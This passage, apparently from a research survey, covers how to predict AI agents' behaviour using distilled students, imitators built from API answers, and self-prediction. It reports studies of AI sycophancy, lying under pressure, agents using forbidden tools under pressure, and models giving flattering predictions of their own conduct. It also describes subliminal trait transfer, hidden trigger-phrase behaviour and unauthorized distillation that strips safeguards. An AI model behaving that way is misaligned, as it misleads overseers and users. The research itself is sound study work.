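The paper's formula for the chance that another guess adds treats guesses as independent. If the first guess has a 50% chance of being right and the second has a 20% chance, the formula adds only 10 percentage points for the second, because the first would already have been right half the time. But the opponent plays only one move, so two different guesses can't both be right, and the second adds the full 20 points. The formula also overestimates the total when it gives every guess the same chance. At 31.3% per guess, three guesses would include the right move 68% of the time (own arithmetic),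 but Ye and colleagues measured 54.7%, since a model's second and third choices are usually worse than its first.

The chess experiment tested a simpler version of the rule. A separate predictor estimated the chance that each guess was right, and the player prepared replies only to guesses rated above 50%. This used fewer extra tokens than always preparing one, two or three replies, and it saved more time than always preparing one or two.

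That result is a little surprising, because at most one move can have a better than even chance, so with accurate estimates the player would never prepare more than one reply at a time. The separate predictor may have ranked the moves better than GPT-5 did by its own confidence, or its estimates may have been too high, so that the player prepared several replies at once. The result could also be due to chance, since the response times of GPT-5's servers varied from run to run.

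*Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning* (Guan et al., 2026) adjusts how many steps ahead to predict instead of how many alternatives to prepare. On two agent benchmarks, its method was about as fast as the fastest lossless alternative and cost 30% less in total.

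## Distilled students and how often they agree with the teacher

Turning down a large model's reasoning saves time, but every guess still requires running the large model. A distilled student takes far less compute per guess because it is usually much smaller than its teacher. Some of the draft models in earlier sections were distilled students. Developers usually judge a student by how well it does its tasks, but a student used for prediction has to give the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones.

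### What the student learns from

The most direct method uses the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher gives option i the probability p_i and the student gives it q_i. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the *loss*

L = −Σ p_i × ln q_i

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. With the customer-support agent as the teacher and the draft model from the speculative decoding example as the student, the loss is 1.036, and a perfect match would reduce it to 0.961 (own arithmetic). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who introduced this method in 2015, also raised the temperature of both models during training, so that the student learned more from the options the teacher thought unlikely.

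Someone who has only the teacher's text can still train the student on it. The loss at each position is then −ln q for the token the teacher picked. If the teacher samples each token with probability p_i, the average loss over many samples matches the formula above. The student needs more data this way, because each sample shows only one of the teacher's possible choices. The average no longer matches if someone filters the samples. For example, a student trained only on the teacher's correct answers learns to imitate a teacher that makes fewer mistakes than the real one.

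### Training on the student's own text

Training only on the teacher's text leaves the student with the free-running problem. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst case in which the error grows with the square of the length of the sequence. Suppose a student picks the wrong action 1% of the time when the history is the teacher's, and is always wrong after its first mistake. It will average 0.53 mistakes over 10 actions and 1.97 over 20, almost four times as many. If every mistake were corrected before the next action, it would average 0.1 mistakes over 10 actions and 0.2 over 20 (own arithmetic).

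*On-policy distillation* addresses this by training the student on text that it writes itself:

1. The student answers a prompt on its own.
2. The teacher processes that answer and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own outputs with feedback from the teacher, so the student learns what the teacher would do after the student's mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) found that this approach beat the usual methods on summarization, translation and arithmetic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cautions that the theoretical guarantees from imitation learning research may not apply exactly to language models.

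On-policy training should help most with predicting final decisions. If a student distilled from a support agent looks up the wrong order, this training may help it notice the mistake, look up the right order and still reach the teacher's decision about the refund. But it still predicted the first action incorrectly, and it can't recover if that action ended the case.

### How two equally accurate models can disagree

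Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If both are wrong, they have given the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one is right. How often they agree depends on how many mistakes they share (own arithmetic).

| Both wrong | Both right | Only one right | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 68% |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 80% |
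| 20 | 80 | 0 | 100% |

The second row is what we would expect if the models made their mistakes independently. Two models with accuracies a and b agree on at least a + b − 1 of the questions and at most 1 − |a − b|. Two models that are each 95% accurate must therefore agree on at least 90% of questions, even if neither has learned anything from the other. Equal accuracy is weakest as evidence of agreement when the questions are hard, which is when a prediction is likely to be most useful.

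### Does distillation produce a copy?

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a student's top choice matched its teacher's on new examples. The students were trained only on the teacher's probabilities, without the correct answers. The tasks below are judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and recognizing objects in photographs (ImageNet). Some teachers were single networks, and others averaged the probabilities of five networks.

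| Task and teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, one network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews, five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| Photographs, one network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| Photographs, five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

The first row is close to the worked example. The student was slightly more accurate than its teacher, so it can't have copied the teacher exactly. If the two had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed 68% of the time. Based on the three figures in that row, the student repeated about 92% of the teacher's correct answers and about 65% of its mistakes (own arithmetic). Anyone using this student as a surrogate would not predict about a third of the teacher's mistakes.

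Some of the agreement doesn't come from copying, since two good models often agree because both are right. Stanton and colleagues checked for this by training a second student in the same way from a different teacher. In tests on small images, the second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did.

But distillation does pass on some mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared distilled students with identical networks trained without a teacher. The networks classified sprays of particles from collisions. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the network trained without a teacher did.

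### Why the students fell short

Stanton and colleagues found that students fell short of full agreement with their teacher even when the two networks were identical in design, so a student's size does not fully explain the shortfall. Making the student deeper than the teacher's networks raised agreement by only 2 or 3 percentage points. More varied training data also helped a little, but the highest agreement with a teacher made of five networks was still only 86% on small images.

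Students disagreed with their teachers mainly because training did not find the right weights. In a simplified test, a small student network with the same architecture as its teacher matched it on only 79% of the training examples after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given the student a perfect match.

Training changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the loss, so it can get stuck at a solution that no small step improves, even if a better one exists. The researchers tested this by starting the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, the student got stuck. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights did not help. Agreement on new examples was 77.1%, compared with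 77.2% from a different random start.

These were small image classifiers, and agreement was over 99% on the easiest task, recognizing handwritten digits. But *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used the same measure on several datasets and also found that agreement was always below 100%.

### Students that are language models

For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared students' final answers with their teachers' on mathematics and common-sense questions. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and came from the same families as their teachers (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3). Small Qwen students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 89.1% of answers in one set of simple arithmetic problems and 94.5% in another. On easy problems, however, two models can agree often just because both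 are right.

More accurate students did not agree with their teachers more often. On four of the six mathematics sets, the correlation between accuracy and agreement was too weak to distinguish from chance, and on the other two it was negative. Agreement also declined as the students got larger. Distillation made the students' written reasoning more like the teacher's, as measured by word overlap, but this similarity was not related to accuracy either. Someone choosing a surrogate by test scores could therefore easily pick the worse predictor.

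Someone who uses a student to predict its teacher needs to know how often the two agree, but developers rarely publish that figure. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) notes that there is no general norm for reporting what a student loses in training.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

The best-known students of a reasoning model are the six distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. They have 1.5, 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek started from existing open models, using Meta's Llama for the 8B and 70B students and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 for the other four. It then trained them on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The students were trained on sampled text, without the teacher's probabilities or the reinforcement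 learning that had taught R1 to reason.

The method produced capable small models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the 32B and 70B students outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics. DeepSeek also found that distilling into small models worked better than running the same reinforcement learning on them directly.

The training data were less suited to building predictors of R1. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, reports that about 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems and that DeepSeek kept only answers that passed a check. The students therefore saw few of the teacher's mistakes. The samples also came from a version of R1 partway through its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, reports that R1 went through another round of reinforcement learning afterwards.

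There appears to be no published count of how often any of these students gives the same answer as R1, but two papers have measured looser kinds of similarity. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found that larger students' responses resembled R1's more closely than smaller students' did. *ReJump* (2025) mapped how models move between possible solutions as they reason, and found that the students' patterns were mostly closer to R1's than to those of the models they were trained from. Both results suggest that the students adopted R1's way of working, but two models can reason in the same style and still choose differently. Meng's 92% acceptance rate measures how well one of these students predicts another, not how well either predicts R1.

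The students would probably be poor surrogates for R1 as an agent. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare how distilled models and their teachers use tools, but the Qwen-based R1 students failed too many customer-service tasks to be compared. The researchers instead trained their own student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on 200 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored its similarity to Claude from 0 to 1 on habits such as which optional tools it used and whether it checked its work after changing a record. They left out tools that every successful agent has to use, because agreement on those is not a sign of copying.

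Training raised the student's similarity to Claude from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to R1, which was not its teacher, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A simpler measure, which compared whole sequences of tool calls, rose by about the same amount for Claude and R1, so it apparently reflected the student's general improvement at the task. Stanton and colleagues included their second student to expose this same problem. A similarity of 0.72 is still modest, since the 18 large models that Yang and colleagues also scored against Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from about 0.72 to 0.84, but the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable.

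### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits of its teacher that are not visible in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported this effect and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The researchers instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student then named "cat" as its favourite animal more often than before.

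This worked when teacher and student were built on the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues generally saw no transfer otherwise. They attribute the transfer to the models' shared starting weights. In simplified form, let Δ be the weight change that made the teacher favour cats. That change also shifts the teacher's outputs on number lists slightly, by about JΔ, where J describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One training step on the numbers moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of that step with Δ is |JΔ|², which can't be negative, so learning the numbers moves the student towards the teacher's weights. If the student has different starting weights, the same numbers correspond to a different weight change, which isn't guaranteed to move it towards the teacher.

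Later experiments complicate this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models whose histories they could control, again using number lists. They counted the runs in which the student ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than in any comparison run without a biased teacher.

| What teacher and student had in common | Share of runs with a clear effect | Median rise in those runs |
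| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but the effect is far weaker without one. This difference largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities on the students' own text. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students built on the teacher's base had no consistent advantage. The probabilities give the student more information because they include the teacher's raised probability for the animal's name even where the name never appears.

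Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small adapter, but Tang and colleagues still saw it in one small model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13.0% with no system prompt (the untrained model's rate was 8.9%). If this holds for other traits, a surrogate should get the same instructions when predicting as it had in training.

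### Choosing the surrogate's base model

These results favour building a surrogate on the target's own base model, particularly when only sampled text is available for training. A surrogate with a different base might match the target on everything its trainer thought to test and still lack a preference that the target shows only in rare situations. Sharing a base may also help the surrogate copy the target more closely. Stanton and colleagues' students copied their teachers almost perfectly when they started close to the teacher's final weights, and an agent that a developer has lightly adapted from a base model probably still has weights close to the base model's.

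The evidence is indirect, since the subliminal learning experiments tested preferences for things like animals and trees, and none of them measured how often a student makes the same decisions as the teacher. The target's base model is also normally as large as the target, so a surrogate built on it saves no computation unless somebody compresses it. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes one way to combine compression with distillation, using on-policy distillation to restore the reasoning of models with very few bits per weight.

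R1's students have neither advantage, because they started from Qwen and Llama models instead of R1's own base and learned from sampled text. Hidden traits transferred least with this combination.

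## Imitators built only from a model's answers

DeepSeek trained R1's students on text from its own model. An outsider can do something similar by sending questions to a model's public service, saving the replies and using them to train another model, called an *imitator*.

Anyone who can question the target could also ask it directly what it would do in a given situation. A training set of 1,000 answers costs about as much as 1,000 direct questions, so an imitator can save money only for someone who needs more predictions than there are training examples. But an imitator can also be faster than the target, it keeps working if the provider cuts off access to the target, and the predictor can use it without showing the provider which situations they care about.

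### Copying the skill, the answers or the function

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three goals for someone who copies a model through its answers:

- *Task accuracy* means that the copy is correct at least as often as the target.
- *Fidelity* means that the copy gives the target's answers, including the wrong ones, on a chosen range of inputs.
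- *Functional equivalence* means that the copy gives the target's answer to every possible input.

Suppose a shop allows refunds through day 30, but its support agent refuses them on day 30. A copy built for accuracy would grant a day-30 refund, and a copy with high fidelity would refuse it. A functionally equivalent copy would also match the agent on inputs that never occur in practice, such as an order dated next year.

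A copy used for prediction needs fidelity, meaning agreement with the target on a stated range of inputs. A copy built for accuracy can be a worse predictor because it is better at the job and answers correctly where the target would make a mistake. A predictor doesn't need functional equivalence, which is agreement on every possible input, since only the situations that the target will actually meet matter.

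An imitator may also find it practically impossible to reach functional equivalence by asking questions. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that respond to only a tiny fraction of inputs. With 12 hidden neurons and inputs that take 256 values each, that fraction can be about one in 4.3 billion (own arithmetic), so somebody asking at random would need billions of questions to find the response. An agent with a private instruction to act differently when it sees a particular phrase would pose the same problem.

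The researchers reconstructed functionally equivalent copies of networks with a single hidden layer, but they needed the networks' raw scores at high precision. Large language models have many more layers, and someone who sees only a model's text doesn't have its raw scores.

### How close training on answers gets

For larger networks, Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on the target's answers. One target was an image classifier that had learned from a billion Instagram pictures, and they collected its answers on 1.3 million public pictures. On a lenient measure that considers each model's top five choices, the best copy agreed with the target 96.2% of the time. A network of the same design, trained on the pictures' official labels without any access to the target, agreed with it 95.1% of the time, so using the target's answers added only about one percentage point.

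Another target sorted small colour pictures into ten categories and was right 95.8% of the time. A copy trained on 250 of its answers and a supply of unlabelled pictures agreed with it 88.8% of the time. A second copy, given 4,000 answers instead of 250, agreed with the target 94.0% of the time and was right 93.3% of the time. Given the two models' accuracies and their rate of agreement, the second copy can have repeated at most 58% of the target's mistakes (own arithmetic).

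The researchers also tested whether training could reach perfect fidelity under ideal conditions. They repeatedly trained networks on the same set of answers from a classifier of clothing pictures, then compared the results. In some runs they fixed all the random choices in training, which left only small numerical differences in the hardware's arithmetic.

| Random choices in training | Ordinary test pictures | Pictures altered to fool the target | Random noise |
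| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Different | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

If two copies trained on the same answers disagree, at least one must differ from the target. Agreement was also much lower on unusual inputs such as noise. The exact figures won't carry over to language models, because these were small classifiers and noise is stranger than anything a support agent will read. The results still suggest that an imitator tested on routine cases may do considerably worse on unusual ones.

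A model can sometimes be copied without knowing its design, but *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites evidence that knowing the design raises the copy's fidelity. Companies that sell access to closed models often keep the design secret.

### Imitators of ChatGPT

The best-known early test on language models is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The imitators picked up ChatGPT's style and followed instructions better than before, and human raters judged them favourably. But they improved little on tasks the training data did not cover, and the raters had trouble noticing that they still fell short of ChatGPT in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving.

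An imitator that matches an agent's tone but not its decisions is a poor predictor. For example, an imitator of the support agent might write a polite refusal in exactly the agent's tone when the agent would have approved the refund. Someone reading the two models' replies side by side could easily overrate the imitator, so a useful test has to compare decisions.

The paper attributed much of the shortfall to the imitators' base models, which were far weaker than ChatGPT. It concluded that a group with an equally capable base model could easily mimic another model's behaviour. Open models have improved greatly since then, as the models trained on R1's outputs show.

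The 2023 finding about unfamiliar tasks may no longer hold either. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes internal research in which distillation produced large gains in coding, tool use and reasoning. Anthropic also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic wants governments to act against unauthorized distillation, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

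All of this concerns skill, and a stronger base model doesn't necessarily imitate the target more faithfully. It can solve more problems without learning from the target, so it may well make its own mistakes instead of the target's. The most direct evidence for agents comes from Xu and colleagues' small model, which learned only from the target's actions and matched 64 to 75% of its decisions.

### The collection of Claude's answers

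Companies have allegedly built imitators on a far larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it said broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
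| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's September report covered seven developers, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The report attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and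 July, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same three months, and over 12 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The two Alibaba counts can't be added together because their periods overlap.

Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence, but it relied largely on its own records, such as network addresses and account data, which outsiders can't check. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that US agencies including the FBI named six Chinese companies in a similar warning on 8 September. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. Anthropic shares technical evidence with the authorities, so the warning may not be independent confirmation.

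China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that calling it an attack was a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times. The companies appear to have said little in public. When Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, who said the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress. Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named less than three months later.

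### Do the resulting models behave like Claude?

Even if all the accusations are true, they would show only that these companies collected Claude's answers and trained on them. No one appears to have published a count of how often a Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek model makes the same decision as Claude in the same situation. The closest measurement is from Yang and colleagues, who trained a student model on 200 of Claude's runs and found that its tool use became moderately more similar to Claude's.

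There are reasons to expect these models to imitate Claude poorly. Their developers presumably wanted capable products and had no reason to preserve Claude's mistakes. DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude for political replies that would suit Chinese censorship, and these were probably not what Claude would have said by default. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled without permission. If so, such a model would comply with some requests that Claude refuses, and anyone using it to predict Claude would be wrong about those.

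Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot passed their own users' conversations to Claude and trained models on its replies. An imitator trained on real conversations should predict Claude's everyday behavior better than one trained on invented questions. Anthropic says the practice also exposed users' private information.

The same episode shows that answers may not come from the model someone thinks they are questioning. According to Infobae's account of the report, Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. If that is right, someone building an imitator of Kimi at the time could have collected some of Claude's answers by mistake.

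An imitator of Claude is also a looser guide to an agent that runs on Claude with a company's own instructions, tools and records.

### What a training set costs

Anthropic's February statement gives the number of exchanges but not the number of tokens, so any price estimate depends on an assumption about their length. Exame gives a list price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable, Anthropic's more advanced line. The table shows our own calculations at that price for short answers of 500 tokens and long answers of 5,000.

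| Training set | Short answers | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 answers for one narrow task | $25 | $250 |
| 16 million exchanges (the three developers in February) | $400,000 | $4 million |
| 151 million exchanges (Alibaba, May to July) | $3.8 million | $37.8 million |

The two larger estimates are probably too high per output token, because most of the collection targeted the less advanced Opus models. They also leave out the text Claude read, which can be much longer than its reply when an agent works on a long task. None of these figures measures what the developers paid.

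The answers are cheap for someone who only wants to predict one agent on one kind of task. Permission may be the larger obstacle, since Anthropic and its rivals say that cloning their models by distillation without authorization breaches their terms of service.

### When the target changes

An imitator copies the target as it was when somebody collected the answers. Infobae reports that Alibaba's campaign targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but by August some of the users in Anthropic's report were already working with Opus 5. A model trained on Alibaba's collection would imitate the older versions. It could still help predict an agent whose operator still used one of those versions.

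The developers seem to have treated old answers as less valuable. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. For a predictor, mixing answers from two versions can be worse than starting again. Suppose the old version chose A over B 80% of the time in some situation, and the new one chooses A 30% of the time. An imitator trained on equal numbers of answers from both would learn to choose A 55% of the time, so its best guess would be A, although the new version usually chooses B (own arithmetic).

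How much accuracy an imitator loses when its target is updated depends on which decisions the update changes. If an imitator matched 75% of the old target's decisions and the update changed 10% of them, it will match between 65% and 85% of the new target's (own arithmetic). Its accuracy can improve if the update corrects mistakes that the imitator never copied. The imitator has gone stale for a purpose when its agreement with the current target falls below the break-even accuracy for that purpose. In this example, it would still be accurate enough for a bargain that needs 60%, but somebody would have to test it again for one that needs 70%.

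A new version usually has a new name, but an operator can change an agent's instructions or tools without telling anyone. A predictor can check for this by asking the target the same 100 questions at regular intervals. If the target normally repeats 90% of its earlier decisions, chance alone will move that figure by about 3 percentage points, so a drop to 80% would be strong evidence of a change. With short answers at the price above, each check would cost about $2.50 (own arithmetic).

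## Asking a different model what the target will do

Someone who needs only a few predictions can skip the training, describe the situation to an existing model and ask what the target will do. They can show the model a record of the target's past behaviour and ask for a forecast, or tell the model to play the target and see what it does.

One option is to ask the target's own model, which has the weights that will make the decision. Answering "would you approve this refund?" takes far less computation than handling the whole complaint. But asking the target's own model is better than asking a different one only if it has information about its own behaviour that the other model lacks.

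### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found some evidence that models do. They gave a model a short prompt, such as a sequence of numbers to continue, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the model about a property of the answer it would give, such as whether the number would be even. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

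The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 of these questions about its own behaviour. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's behaviour, and repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. They tested the models on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data.

| Target | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
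| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The simplest baseline is to always guess the most common answer to each type of question. Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline (GPT-4o scored 32.6% when predicting itself). GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 training examples, at 35.2%.

A model that predicts itself may also keep up with its own updates, which an imitator can't do. Binder and colleagues changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but didn't train it on any new questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

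The researchers suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reads the property off it. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, which don't fit into a single internal step. The models could not beat the baseline when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether a film review they wrote would be positive. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%.

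Self-prediction therefore worked where it was least needed, since running the target for a one-word answer takes about as much computation as asking it to predict itself. An agent's run can take hundreds of steps, and these results give no evidence that a model can predict such a run.

### A test on behaviour that matters

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested predictions of more consequential behaviour, such as lying under pressure or breaking a company's rules. They used nine models from six developers and ran three of the models with reasoning both on and off, which made twelve targets. Most of the methods they compared required no training.

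They divided each of nine evaluations into *conditions* and measured how often each target behaved in a certain way in each one. In the evaluation of sycophancy, for example, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the target abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. A predictor has to estimate the rate for every subject. Its score is the *Pearson correlation* between the predicted rates p_i and the measured rates y_i:

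r = Σ(p_i − p̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(p_i − p̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Here p̄ and ȳ are the averages over all conditions. The correlation measures how well a predictor identifies where the behaviour is more common, not how accurately it estimates the rates. Suppose the target gives in 10% of the time in history, 20% in law and 30% in physics. A predictor that estimates 40%, 50% and 60% gets a perfect score of 1, although every estimate is 30 percentage points too high. A predictor that gives the same rate for every condition, which is the equivalent of always guessing the most common answer, scores zero.

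Even a perfect predictor would usually score below 1, because the measured rates contain sampling noise. A true rate of 30%, measured on 20 questions, has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the true rates also vary between subjects by about 10 points, half the variance in the measurements is noise, and someone who knew every true rate would score √0.5, or 0.71 (own arithmetic). This limit is the *noise ceiling*, and it plays the same role for rates as self-agreement does for single decisions. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it by simulating pairs of repeated measurements and excluded any combination of target and evaluation with a ceiling below 0.71.

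The table shows average correlations for three amounts of information. In the last column, the figure for an outside predictor with the target's record comes from Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model that was not one of the targets. The other two figures come from averaging the other models' predictions about themselves and using the average as a prediction of the target.

| Information given | Target asked about itself | Target asked about AI agents in general | Outside predictor |
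| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The target's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 |
| The exact questions used in the evaluation | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Information improved the predictions, but asking the target about itself did not. When the researchers gave the target the exact questions, it predicted its own behaviour about as well whether they asked about the target itself or about "capable AI agents in general". When they gave it its own record, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 did with the same record, by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19).

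Claude Sonnet 4 might simply be better at reading records. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had six of the models each read the records of all six. The average correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another model's.

The +0.35 in the last row should also be interpreted carefully, because averaging many models' answers removes noise that a single model's answers still contain. In the fairer comparison, between single models, each model's answers about itself correlated with its own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25. The answers seem to describe how AI assistants usually behave and contain very little specific to the model giving them.

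Where models' predictions about themselves differed from their predictions about AI agents in general, the difference was mostly flattering. When a high rate of a behaviour was harmful, models that had only a description of the situation predicted a rate for themselves that was, on average, 15 percentage points lower than the rate they predicted for AI agents in general. In an evaluation of whether agents use forbidden tools under pressure, their predictions about themselves were 42 points too low on average. Someone who has to rely on a model's predictions about bad behaviour will therefore get a less biased answer by asking about AI agents in general than by asking the model about itself.

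Larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the most capable models scored +0.36 when given the exact questions, and the smaller ones scored +0.32.

The best method in the study predicted the target's rate in each condition by averaging the other models' measured rates, without asking any model for a prediction. Its correlation was +0.53. This method requires measurements of the other models in the same conditions, and it works only when the target resembles them. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy was specific to the model, since the same subjects are hard for most models. For violations of an airline's booking policy, the figure was about 97%, and the average of the other models was useless as a predictor (correlation −0.09).

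### Why the two studies disagree

Blandfort and Pawar gave four newer models the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used, and reproduced part of the original result. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, where always guessing the most common property would score 43.2%. But it barely improved at predicting its rates of behaviour from a description, where the correlation went from +0.18 to +0.19.

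The researchers suggest that the answer to a single prompt is already present inside the model as it processes that prompt, so training only has to teach the model to report it. They think a rate over many situations emerges only when the model acts in all of them, and is not stored anywhere in the model. They describe this as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it.

Another drawback of training a model on its own behaviour is that the training changes that behaviour. In a separate experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models on how often they agreed with various kinds of statement. The models became better at predicting these rates, but the rates also shifted, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

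Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. Many of their questions were about whether a change to a prompt would change the model's answer. They defined *skill* as a predictor's score minus the score of a dummy predictor that always gave the most common outcome, or the average for numerical questions.

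Current models had some skill, but they made simple mistakes. When the researchers inserted a misleading statement into a school mathematics problem, GPT-5.5's answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, although it had predicted that its answer would not change. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code would use one of Python's built-in functions, because that is the usual way to solve the problem, but it did so in only one of five attempts. The model had predicted what a typical programmer would write, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that self-descriptions are generic.

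Zeng and colleagues then trained small models to predict how often an edit would change an answer, and had them predict each other as well as themselves. Qwen3-8B could predict Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour better than Llama could. The exception was the pair of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, where each model was the better predictor of its own behaviour. A predictor's general ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it was the same model as the target.

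### The right model on the wrong input

Running the target itself took the most resources of the methods Blandfort and Pawar tested. They assumed that the predictor did not have the real test questions, so another model, GPT-5.5, used a description of each condition to write 25 substitute scripts, each with up to five user messages. The target went through every script twice, and a third model judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Each condition therefore took 50 conversations and between 50 and 250 calls to the target (own arithmetic), compared with 20 short questions when the target predicted its own behaviour from the real test questions.

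These runs used the target's actual weights, so the model was an exact copy, but their correlation with the target's behaviour in the real evaluation averaged only +0.14.

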